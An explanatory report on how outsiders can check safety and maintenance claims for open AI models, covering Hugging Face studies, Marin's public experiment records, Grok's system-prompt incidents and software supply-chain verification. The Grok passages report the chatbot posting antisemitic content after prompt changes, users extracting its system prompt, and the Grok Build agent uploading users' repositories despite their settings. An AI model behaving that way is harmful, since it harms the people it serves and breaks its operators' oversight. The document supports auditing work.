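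The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to sort commits into three traditional types of software maintenance using only the commit messages. Corrective commits fix faults, perfective commits improve something that already works, and adaptive commits adjust the software to a new environment. A message such as "Update README.md" could describe a corrected spelling mistake or the deletion of a safety warning, so a checker has to read the change itself.

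The researchers also divided models into a high-maintenance and a low-maintenance group. They used a clustering algorithm with six measures:

- the total number of commits;
- the number of commits per month;
- the average time between commits;
- the longest period without one;
- the number of people who contributed;
- the share of discussions that someone had closed.

These measures may help someone choose a model that its developer still maintains, but automatic commits can make a model look better maintained than it is. Suppose a training program uploads the current weights every 500 steps of a 10,000-step run. The repository gains 20 commits, perhaps in one afternoon, though nobody has examined any of them. Another developer trains a model privately, tests it for a month and uploads it once. Judged by the number of commits, the first model looks better maintained. Before counting, the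 checker should exclude commits with standard messages or suspiciously regular timing, much as Scorecard ignores reviews by bots.

The 2024 study covered more than 200,000 commits from over 50,000 models. It sorted the commits into finer categories designed for machine learning, such as "Parameter Tuning", "Model Structure" and "Training Infrastructure". The researchers found that projects with intensive collaboration had better documentation, and that releases tended to include larger updates, particularly to documentation.

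The same study found only about 1,200 releases, or roughly one for every 42 models. A promise to test "every release" is hard to check on Hugging Face if the developer never marks releases. The checker then has to decide what counts as one, and the safest choice is to count every commit that changes the weights.

### New weights under an old name

Developers often change a model's weights without announcing a new version. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were not reflected in the model's version name or documentation.

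A safety test result applies only to the weights that the developer tested. Suppose a model card reports that a model refused 97% of dangerous requests, and the developer replaces the weights in June without editing the card. The 97% then describes a model that is no longer the default download. A checker can catch this by comparing when the weights last changed with when the result first appeared in the card. However, matching dates don't prove that the result belongs to those weights unless the developer identified the exact file, for example with a signature.

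Version numbers were a poor guide to what had changed in a model. Hugging Face had no official numbering system, and Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 naming practices. Major versions had more kinds of change on average than minor ones (31 compared with 10). But when the researchers grouped the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between the two. A developer who promised to repeat the safety tests for every major version could therefore skip them after an equally important change by calling the new version minor.

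All 52,227 models came from 299 base models, mainly through fine-tuning (further training on new data) and quantization (storing parameters less precisely to save space). Someone who fine-tunes a model may copy the safety section of the original model's card. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to dangerous requests, so the checker should find out whether the tests in that section were run on the original model or the fine-tuned one.

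### How many model cards mention safety?

Two studies give very different answers. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 usable models from June 2024, excluding repositories with private files or history. About 15.9% of the models had some documentation of an evaluation, and 2.2% had some documentation of risks or limitations.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had what the paper calls "safety-specific fields".

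| | Chakraborti and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 456,545 usable models | The 500 most downloaded |
| Date of the data | June 2024 | January 2026 |
| What they looked for | A filled-in section on risks, biases and limitations | Words related to safety |
| Share of models that had it | 2.2% | 75.2% |

The two samples contain different kinds of models, so the gap between them doesn't show that documentation improved thirty-fold in 19 months. Individuals uploaded about 88% of the models in the larger sample, and many of these were probably experiments that hardly anyone else used. The 500 most popular models include many from companies such as Meta and Google.

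The tests also differed in strictness. Some software automatically creates model cards containing placeholder phrases such as "More information needed". Chakraborti and colleagues removed this text before counting, and found much less documentation of risks than an earlier study had reported. A checker should do the same, because an empty heading comes from the template and isn't evidence of work by the developer.

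The 15.9% figure may overstate how many cards report safety evaluations, because a card's evaluation section can contain only scores on mathematics and general knowledge.

#### Does evaluating a model go with documenting its risks?

Chakraborti and colleagues also tested whether developers who report evaluations are more likely to document risks. They used a smaller group of models with public training data and known sizes (7,902 models according to the abstract, but 7,092 in the tables). They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor while holding the others constant. If p is the probability that a card documents risks, the odds are p / (1 − p).

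The coefficient for reporting an evaluation was 0.913, which multiplies the odds of documenting risks by e^0.913, or about 2.49. The paper describes models with a reported evaluation as "149.2% more likely" to document risks, but that figure is the increase in the odds, not the probability. If 5% of models without a reported evaluation documented risks, their odds would be 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Similar models with one would have odds of about 0.131, which is a probability of about 11.6%, so they would be about 2.3 times as likely to document risks.

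The researchers then looked at 789 of these models that competed on Hugging Face's language model leaderboard. All of them had gone through the leaderboard's tests, so the researchers compared them by accuracy instead. Each increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks, so a high score is no sign that the developer also looked for dangers. The researchers suggest that competing on performance may draw attention away from safety.

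Apart from the leaderboard results, the study's evidence that models were evaluated comes from what developers wrote in their model cards. A conscientious developer may simply fill in more sections than a careless one, and a filled-in section doesn't prove that the evaluation took place.

#### What a keyword search can and cannot show

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words based on a list of AI risks from NIST, the American standards institute. They refer to "fields" but also note that safety information was often buried in general text, so the 75.2% is probably the share of cards with at least one matching word anywhere.

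The most common categories were information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256). Developers are unlikely to have tested half the models for those dangers, so some matches may come from ordinary uses of such words, for example in a description of a chemistry benchmark.

A more serious problem is that a keyword search treats very different statements alike. These three sentences would all match a search for "safety":

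- "For safety, check the model's answers, which may be harmful."
- "Our safety test had 200 dangerous requests, and the model refused 190."
- "This model has had no safety evaluation."

Only the second reports a test. The third is realistic, since Marin's developers put a similar statement in the card for Marin 32B. That card also has a completed section on risks and a long table of capability scores. A program that checked for completed sections would count the card as documenting both evaluation and risks, even though the developers state that they did no safety evaluation.

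A keyword search is more informative when it finds nothing. If a card contains no word related to safety in any language, it almost certainly doesn't report a safety test, though the developer may have published one elsewhere. Keyword searches can therefore rule cards out, but someone has to read the rest, because a safety section may contain nothing a checker can verify. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained only general warnings, without a test method or any failures that the developers had observed.

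The comparisons between models are more reliable than the total, because the same search was applied to every card. The developer's identity predicted the amount of safety language much better than the number of downloads, which explained less than 1% of the variation. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety language than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Some declarations are missing from the model card. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, for example, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it. However, usage policies mostly restrict what users may do, so they are rarely evidence about what the developer did before release.

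### Marin: registering experiments before running them

Marin, a project to build language models in the open, leaves a far fuller record. It began at Stanford University and is now part of Open Athena, a non-profit organisation. Marin's guidelines set out how each experiment should proceed:

1. Someone opens a GitHub issue that describes the experiment and states a hypothesis or goal.
2. A developer opens a pull request with the code, the result of a very small trial run and a cost estimate for the full experiment.
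3. Someone reviews the code and the trial result.
4. If the reviewer approves, the full experiment runs.
5. The developers add the results and their analysis to the issue.

The guidelines describe the hypothesis as a preregistration, a prediction that researchers publish before they see the results. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to find something unexpected and claim they were looking for it all along. The issue should also link to the training logs on Weights & Biases, a website for tracking experiments.

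Several of Marin's rules make its record easier to follow. The name of an experiment's code file must contain the issue number. Under the contribution rules, a pull request's description becomes the message of the squashed commit and should end with the number of the issue the pull request came from. Someone with only a git clone can therefore trace a commit to the experiment's issue number, which is often impossible in projects that squash their changes. The approval is still only on GitHub. New contributors also ask for reviews in a Discord channel, so part of the discussion may be there.

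### One experiment from question to conclusion

In the spring of 2025 Marin's developers wanted to know whether to use a technique called z-loss in all their future training runs. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, Z. If the scores grow very large, training can become unstable. Z-loss discourages this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

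penalty = α(log Z)², where Z = Σ exp(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the score for token i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The developers set α to 0.0001, so a log Z of 10 would add a penalty of 0.01.

Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* is the public report on the runs. The developers' earlier 8-billion-parameter model had been mostly stable, but its training loss had slowly risen at a stage when it should have kept falling. They trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 42 billion tokens each, using two training schedules, with and without the z-loss penalty. The penalty made no visible difference to the loss or the evaluation scores, but it made the weights in the model's last layer considerably larger. The developers concluded that using z-loss by default was "probably fine" but that its behaviour was surprising.

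Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a list on the project's website, includes this experiment. The entry links to issue 935 and the run report, and gives the conclusion as "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." It omits the surprising result, so the full report is worth reading.

The developers followed through on the decision. In the settings for Marin 32B, z-loss has the same strength as in the experiment. They write in the retrospective that z-loss had stopped the last layer's weights from growing late in the training of the 8-billion-parameter model. This is the opposite of what they saw in the small models, but both could be true because the models differed in size and stage of training.

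| Declared step | Trace for the z-loss experiment |
|---|---|
| An issue with a hypothesis or goal | Issue 935; the run report also states the goal |
| A reviewed pull request | Neither the list nor the run report links to one, so the checker has to look for it through the issue |
| The full experiment | Four training runs, with their measurements in the run report |
| Results and conclusion | The run report and the list |
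| Use of the result | The published settings for Marin 32B |

An outsider can thus follow the question, the runs and the decision without trusting a summary written afterwards, but would still need to check the order of events. The run report is dated 4 April, but its last edit was on 18 May, so its date doesn't show when the developers reached their conclusion. To confirm that a second person approved the code before the full runs began, the outsider would compare the approval time with the start times in the logs.

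### What an open record shows about failures

Marin's record is valuable largely because it includes failures. The developers began training Marin 32B in June 2025, and sudden spikes appeared in its loss. Outsiders could see the spikes too. According to Marin's report on the problem, someone posted a chart of the run, and some readers predicted that the model was doomed. The developers tried limiting the size of each update, skipping suspicious updates and changing the training algorithm. None of this worked for long, so they switched to a slightly different architecture, and the spikes disappeared.

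A later mistake is more relevant to a safety checker. In the final stage of training, the model did unexpectedly badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The developers traced this to their own data, which contained questions from the test. They had already changed their code to remove the file with those questions, but the cluster was still using a stored copy from before the change.

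Training on test questions lowered the score in this case, rather than raising it as it normally does, because the training copy used a different format from the test. The developers replaced the mathematics data, repeated the final training stage and published both results. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

The same could happen with a safety evaluation. If the training data included the test's dangerous requests along with model refusals, the model could pass without being safe in general. An outsider with only the weights and a score would find this very hard to detect. With the data recipe and the code, they could search the training data for the test questions. They would also have to check which copy of the data the run used, since in Marin's case the corrected code gave the wrong answer.

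Even this record has gaps and errors. The retrospective gives two issue numbers for the repeated final stage, 1581 and 1681, so a checker would need to open both. The developers also say they accidentally turned off one of their safeguards against spikes for a few thousand steps.

An open record also doesn't guarantee that a second person reviewed every decision. In *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the developers write that one researcher kept the run going all summer, with occasional guidance from a few PhD students. A checker should look especially closely at changes made mid-run, when the loss was spiking and there was pressure to act quickly.

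### Does safety evaluation appear in Marin's record?

Marin 32B apparently had no safety evaluation. The list of selected experiments covers architecture, training speed, data quality, fine-tuning and predictions of how larger models will perform, and includes no safety evaluations. The list is incomplete because the developers choose its entries by hand and include only experiments with a run or a report. But they confirm in the model card that the model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation".

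Marin's developers didn't promise a safety evaluation for this model, so the lack of one in the record is consistent with what they declared. They also recommend caution and state that the model is not for fully autonomous use.

The absence of safety tests matters less than it would for a chatbot. Marin 32B is a base model, which means its developers had not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal test would mostly have confirmed that it didn't refuse them. Tests for dangerous knowledge would still have been useful, since anyone can download the model and train it further.

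Marin's process would suit safety evaluations well. The developers could open an issue naming the test, the model version and the pass mark, and then link the logs and add the result, whether or not the model passed. This would answer most of the questions the checker had to ask about the invented project's evaluations, including whether the team had left out failed runs.

### Comparing four releases

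The question is more pressing for Marin's newest model, Snowball v0.1, because unlike Marin 32B it has gone through post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and may teach it to refuse some of them. Feuer (2026) announced the 67-billion-parameter model on 29 October 2026 in *Post-Training in the Open*. He writes that everything needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and Discord, and that a full technical report will follow in November.

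Feuer links to an evaluation policy in a public GitHub issue and uses it to estimate that Snowball's capabilities are nine to fifteen months behind those of the best open-weight models of similar size. To find out whether the developers also tested Snowball's safety, a checker would start with the policy and then look for the evaluation runs it requires.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is almost the reverse case. OpenAI published the weights but not the training data or development records. In the model card, the company reports that it fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and then tested the result. It also reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and that outside experts reviewed the method.

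This account is much more specific than a general warning, and OpenAI would risk its reputation by inventing it. But it is the developer's own report, and the Hugging Face repository contains no trace of the fine-tuned version, the test runs or the group's discussion. A statement from an outside expert would be better evidence, though it would cover only what OpenAI showed them. An expert who reviewed the method may not have seen the runs.

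Olmo 3 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to Marin. Marin's developers describe Olmo on Google's blog as open source in the same sense as their own model, with public weights, code, data recipes and records of abandoned experiments. This is fairly good evidence about the materials, since they were competing with Olmo and had little reason to flatter it, but it doesn't show whether any particular safety test took place. To check that, someone would have to find the test in the published code and look for a dated result.

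| Release | What outsiders can examine | Evidence about safety testing | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Weights and model card | A detailed account of tests and an internal review | The developer's report, plus outside experts' review of the method |
| Olmo 3 32B | Weights, code, data recipes and experiments | Any tests and results in the published materials | Materials that a checker can search and rerun |
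| Marin 32B | The same, with issues and run logs | A statement that no safety evaluation took place | The developers' statement, consistent with the list of experiments |
| Snowball v0.1 | Similar materials, partly on Discord | Depends on what the public evaluation policy covers | A written policy, which is not proof that the tests ran |

OpenAI's release has the most elaborate safety testing in this table but the least public record of it, while Marin 32B has an unusually full record and no safety testing. A checker who ranked developers by openness would therefore put Marin far ahead of OpenAI, even though OpenAI describes far more safety work.

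Marin's largest training run is a better example for safety claims to follow than any of these releases. The developers began training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026, and anyone can follow the run as it happens. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) links to a GitHub issue that documents the run's design, data and predicted loss. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the developers have also published a prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, after the main stage of training ends on 1 December. An earlier run with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of the loss they had predicted.

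These predictions concern how well the model predicts text, but the same method could also be used for safety. If the developers posted a safety test and a pass mark in the same issue before 1 December, outsiders could later check that neither had changed after the result came in.

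## Checking that the record matches what was released

People rarely use a project's repository directly; they install a package, download a file of weights or talk to a chatbot on a company's servers. If that product wasn't built from the public repository, a clean repository proves little about it. For example, xAI published Grok's prompts to win back trust, but within two months Grok was following instructions that weren't among them.

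### Grok's prompts from February to July 2025

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation to instruct the model. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin added that xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out, and that he was glad the company kept its prompts open.

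Openness helped here, since outsiders caught the change, but they did so by reading the prompt Grok was using. xAI had not yet started publishing its prompts on GitHub. Babuschkin's explanation implies that one employee could change the prompt alone. If xAI had a review rule at the time, nothing enforced it.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's statement, in which xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and admitted that someone had circumvented its existing review process. The company made three pledges:

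- it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change;
- it would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review;
- a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI didn't name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. On GitHub, outsiders would see only the prompts that xAI chose to upload.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A few days later Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, wrote on 10 July that his best guess at the cause was the line about politically incorrect claims and another about media bias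 (*14 posts tagged “grok”*).

xAI then blamed different text. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, has a copy of the company's account. According to xAI, an update to code "upstream" of the bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added a set of deprecated instructions to what the bot received. The underlying language model was not the cause, the company said. Its staff experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines:

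- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- it should understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response;
- it should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI explained that these lines led Grok to go along with whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. The company switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, some 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the added instructions and tested the bot on simulated copies of the posts that had triggered the behavior. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that xAI also rebuilt the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

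The first of the three lines is missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, concluded that xAI didn't publish all of its prompt changes.

Gruber is right that the public files did not contain everything Grok received, but the missing line doesn't show that xAI hid it on purpose. If the company's account is true, the old instructions were in private code, and a faulty update brought them back without anyone editing a prompt file. The public history would look the same if xAI had deliberately kept some prompts private.

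Whether xAI broke its May pledge depends on what "every prompt change that we make to Grok" covers. If it covers any change to the instructions Grok receives, all such changes should appear on GitHub, and the July update broke the pledge. If it covers only deliberate edits to the prompt files, the July incident doesn't show a violation.

xAI also wrote that it follows standard procedures to evaluate and test changes before releasing them to the bot. It described tests of new models and of the bot's prompt, but didn't explain whether the update of 7 July went through any of them. A checker should therefore ask about changes to the surrounding code as well, because a company could review every edit to its prompts and still let a code update alter what the model reads.

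Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, raised a more basic doubt about xAI's explanation. He thought it credulous to blame a prompt, because a small prompt edit couldn't push other companies' models into racism. If he is right, the main failure was in how xAI had trained the model, which a repository of prompts would not show.

Repeating the search for the missing text is better done with short fragments, because a search for the whole sentence could miss a match that differs by one word. For example, one of the added instructions begins "You tell like it is" in the Dutch copy, but the line has an extra "it" where xAI identifies that instruction as a cause.

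### What the prompt repository could verify

A week after the incident, xAI updated the repository as it had promised. Its newer model, Grok 4, had been searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and xAI announced that it had changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. Willison (2025) found the commits. One added an instruction to base responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and another added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity.

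Readers could also see that xAI had tightened, but not removed, the instruction that many people suspected. It had required politically incorrect claims to be "well substantiated". The revised version, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

| Claim | Evidence available to outsiders | Verdict |
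|---|---|---|
| xAI published prompts | The files on GitHub | True |
| xAI announced a prompt change and published it | The commits of July 2025 | True for those edits |
| The published prompts were all that Grok received | xAI's own account of the July incident | False on 7 and 8 July 2025 |
| A second employee reviewed each change | None, because the review took place inside xAI | Not determinable |
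| A team monitored Grok around the clock | None | Not determinable |

Asking the chatbot is an unreliable way for an outsider to find out which prompt is in use, although it worked in February. One user asked Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, for its prompt and got a refusal, which Willison later noted might have been a display fault. When another user did get a prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, Willison suggested that the model might have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt by searching, in which case a match with the repository would not confirm which prompt Grok 4 Heavy was using.

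Willison recommended that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt, because he thought its manual process was not good enough. Automatic updates would keep someone from forgetting to upload a file, but they would have missed the July instructions if those were in code that the publishing program didn't read.

### How xAI has kept the repository since

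In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing its full system prompts. The institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, listed prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and two other uses. It found no such transparency for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps and logged the changes, though Willison had found that the published versions left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

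The updates then appear to have stopped. xAI's GitHub account is now named SpaceXAI, and in September 2026 its list of repositories showed that "grok-prompts" was last updated on 18 November 2025. The company had updated three of its other repositories that month. The prompt repository had 66 open issues and 27 open pull requests, so people were still sending feedback. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page in an index of GitHub projects, describes the repository as "actively updated", but a checker should rely instead on the date in the health check further down the page, which puts the last commit six months earlier.

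Ten months without an update could mean that xAI stopped changing its prompts or that it stopped publishing the changes. The second seems much more likely for a product under active development, but proving it would require a copy of a later prompt. Grok's behaviour did change. In January 2026 xAI said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). xAI said it did this with "technological measures", which could be filters outside the prompt, so the lack of a matching commit doesn't show that it broke its pledge.

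An old public prompt can mislead critics as well as supporters. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* cites a line about judging ages in image requests as an instruction Grok was following. Grok may well have been following it, but the public copy was about two months old when the controversy broke. It would be safer to call the line the latest instruction xAI had published.

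### Behaviour that a server can change

xAI turned to GitHub again in July 2026, after a security researcher known as Cereblab examined Grok Build, the company's coding agent. The program runs on the user's computer, and xAI had presented it as working mostly there. Cereblab recorded its network traffic and found that it was sending whole repositories, including their git history, to xAI's cloud storage. In one test a request needed about 192 kilobytes, but the program uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, as a Russian news article, *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026), reports. Turning off the setting "Improve the model" didn't stop the uploads.

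Hours after publishing these results, Cereblab repeated the tests. The uploads had stopped without a new version of the program, because xAI's server was now sending it a setting that disabled them. A source repository would not have shown this change, and xAI could reverse it the same way. xAI later published the program's code, about 845,000 lines, to rebuild trust. The code still contains disabled remnants of the upload function, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*.

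For software like this, watching what the installed program does gives better evidence than reading its source code, though the published code still shows which functions a server could switch on.

### Comparing a package with its source

Software that users install is easier to check because anyone can download the released file and examine it. Four kinds of check can link that file to the public record.

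| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the package with its source tag | The readable files in the package match the public source | Where any compiled files came from |
| Rebuilding the release | The package is what this source and these build tools produce | Whether the source or the tools are sound |
| Build provenance | A named build service made the package, starting from a named commit | Whether anything interfered with the build |
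| A signature on model files | The files haven't changed since a particular signer signed them | How the signer trained or tested the model |

Comparing the package with the source takes the least preparation. The checker records which commit the release's tag points to, because someone could move the tag later. The checker then downloads the package from where users get it, which for Python software is usually the Python Package Index (PyPI), unpacks it, compares it file by file with the source at that commit, and tries to explain every difference.

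Many differences between a package and its source are harmless. Packaging tools add a version number and a description, and projects often leave out their tests to save space. Packaged code with no counterpart in the source needs an explanation, especially if it runs when someone installs or loads the package. Comparing the two works well for Python, where packages often contain readable source, and poorly for compiled programs.

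Such a comparison exposed an attack on Ultralytics, a widely used library for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 attackers got two altered versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, onto PyPI. Both contained code that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. A user compared version 8.3.41 with the source on GitHub, found code in the package that wasn't in the repository, and reported it in a public issue. The maintainers removed the altered versions, but attackers uploaded two more, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, a few days later.

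The attackers had interfered with the automated build, after the point where a reviewer would normally look at the code, so someone who read every commit on the main branch would not have found the mining code. Similarly, a project could carefully review and test a content filter and then ship a package without it, and someone reading the commits would not find the omission.

A mismatch can be an accident. A maintainer may have built the package on a laptop that held an unfinished change, or tagged the wrong commit. Whether the cause was an accident or an attack, the reviews and test runs in the public record don't cover the code that users received.

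### Rebuilding the release

For compiled programs, a checker can rebuild the release from the public source and compare the result with the released file. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a build time stored in the file or a list of files in a different order. Developers have to remove these differences before the comparison can show whether the release matches the source.

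If an independent rebuild matches the released package, the checker knows that nobody added code to the package that isn't in the source. The match is stronger evidence when several people rebuild the software on different machines, since an attacker would have to compromise all of them. But rebuilding won't reveal a harmful change that someone made openly in the source, because every copy would include it.

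Model weights are much harder to rebuild. Training usually involves random choices, which developers can fix in advance, and huge sums that processors may add up in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Such differences can grow over a long training run, so a developer who honestly reruns the same code may get different weights.

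Cost is the other obstacle, since few outsiders could afford to repeat a training run like Marin 32B's, which one researcher kept going for a whole summer. A checker can more realistically repeat the last steps, such as converting the weights to another format or quantizing them. These steps take little compute, often give the same result every time, and are a point where someone could swap one set of weights for another.

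### Build provenance under SLSA

Build provenance is a record of how someone made a file. It contains the file's hash and usually identifies the source repository, the commit and the service that ran the build. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an OpenSSF framework that grades how far users can trust such records. Its requirements for builds have three levels above zero:

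- **Level 1:** provenance exists, though it may be incomplete and is easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build service creates the provenance and signs it.
- **Level 3:** the service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

To use provenance, the checker computes the hash of the downloaded package and confirms that it matches the one in the record. The checker then verifies the signature and confirms that the repository and commit are the expected ones. This last comparison is easy to forget, but without it, a valid signature could be on a package that someone built from an unknown copy of the repository.

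Checking build provenance is much less work than rebuilding the software, but the checker has to trust the build service. Build provenance also doesn't show that anyone reviewed the commit, which would take a separate attestation.

The Ultralytics attack shows the value and limits of these records. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had signed attestations, which accurately recorded that GitHub had built the packages in the project's usual workflow. But the attackers had contaminated stored files that the build reused. Someone who checked only for a valid attestation would have accepted both packages. SLSA's Level 3 requirements rule out this kind of interference between builds.

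The attackers uploaded the later versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly with a PyPI access token, so these versions had no attestations. Missing attestations are a warning sign mainly when a project normally publishes them.

### Signed model files

A developer can also sign model weights. A large model often consists of many files, so a signing tool typically computes a hash of each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025, and NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue the same year. A user who verifies the signature learns that the files are complete and unchanged, and that whoever controlled the signing key or account approved that exact list.

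Checking the signature protects users against a swapped or damaged download. It also helps detect the silent replacement of weights that Ajibode and colleagues found on Hugging Face, because new weights would fail the check against the old signature. The developer could sign the new weights too, but the checker would then have two signatures for two different sets of files.

A signature on model weights doesn't show whether the model passed its safety tests, or was tested at all, because the signing tool only reads the bytes of the files. A developer can include a test report among the signed files. The signature then shows that the report hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signer vouches for it, but the report could still be wrong.

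Signatures are more useful when the test log includes the hash of the weights, since the checker can then confirm that the log and the release refer to the same file. An unsigned log also allows this check if it was public before the release, because nobody can write down the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet.

### The constructed example: the tested file and the released file

The invented project posted its evaluation logs for releases 2.1 and 2.2 on GitHub before it published the models. Suppose each log includes the hash of the weights the team tested. The checker downloads the released weights, computes their hashes and finds that both match the logged hashes.

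The matching hash shows that the released weights already existed when the log reached GitHub. It doesn't prove that the team ran the evaluation on them, since someone could have copied the hash into a log from another run. To test this, the checker could run the same evaluation on the released weights. If the logged refusal rate is 97% and the checker gets 96%, chance could easily explain the difference. A result of 70% would suggest that the log came from another model, or that the two evaluations used different settings.

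For release 2.2, the team also published a quantized version, which takes up a quarter of the space and accounts for most of the downloads. Its hash isn't in any log. The earlier finding that the team evaluated 2.2 in time therefore applies only to the full-size weights, and most users have a file with no recorded safety evaluation. The project promised that every release would pass one, but its policy doesn't specify whether a quantized version counts as a separate release. The checker should report the two files separately and ask the team whether it tested the quantized one, because quantization can change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

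## Detecting altered or manufactured records

So far, the checker has taken the names, dates and approvals in the invented project's record as genuine. A project that wanted to look more careful than it was could change some of them afterwards or create them for show. A false record often conflicts with another record that its maker didn't control, such as an earlier copy of the repository or the hosting site's log, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing it.

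### Why a rewritten history looks normal

Editing an old commit changes its identifier and those of all later commits, but each new identifier matches its commit's content, so Git's integrity checks pass. Someone who downloads the repository for the first time sees an ordinary history.

Git's hashes reveal a change only to people who can compare the new history with an old one. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) points out that even users who kept an earlier copy notice the change only if they update that copy from the affected branch. Automated build systems often download a fresh copy each time, so they have nothing to compare.

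An outsider who kept no copy of the repository may find old commit identifiers in release notes, CI logs and other projects' dependency lists, which often name exact commits. Forks or Software Heritage may still hold the old history.

### Names and dates that anyone can enter

GitHub links a commit to the account that matches the email address written in it, without checking that the account's owner made the commit. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) demonstrated this with two test accounts. A commit made by one appeared under the other's name, and neither account's activity page listed it. In 2021 someone used the names of real developers to add malicious commits to the source code of PHP, a programming language.

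A commit has two dates. The author date is supposed to show when someone wrote the change, and the committer date when someone created this version of the commit. They often differ for good reasons, such as a patch waiting months for a maintainer to apply it. Rebasing normally keeps the author date and sets a new committer date, so a commit's author date is often earlier than its parent's committer date. A committer date earlier than its parent's is suspicious, because the parent has to exist before anyone can build on it. A wrong clock could explain a gap of a few hours, but it is unlikely to explain one of several years.

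A gap of that size helped to expose forged commits in March 2026. Attackers had moved the version tags of trivy-action, which runs the security scanner Trivy in CI, to malicious commits. *Trivy Act IV Aqua Security response*, on Stéphane Robert's blog, explains that the forgeries carried the names, messages and dates of the genuine commits, so the log looked as expected. They still differed from the originals in three ways:

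- they had dates from 2021 or 2022, but their parent was from March 2026;
- GitHub had signed the originals, but the forgeries had no signature;
- each forgery changed a single file, while the originals had changed several.

The release page would not have helped. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* notes that people can move a tag without visibly changing the page or its dates. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* describes another forged commit from the same incident, in the name of a real Trivy maintainer. Its message suggested a security fix, but among many cosmetic edits, the commit switched off a validation step in the release process. A checker who relied on the message and the author's name would have counted it as routine maintenance by a trusted person.

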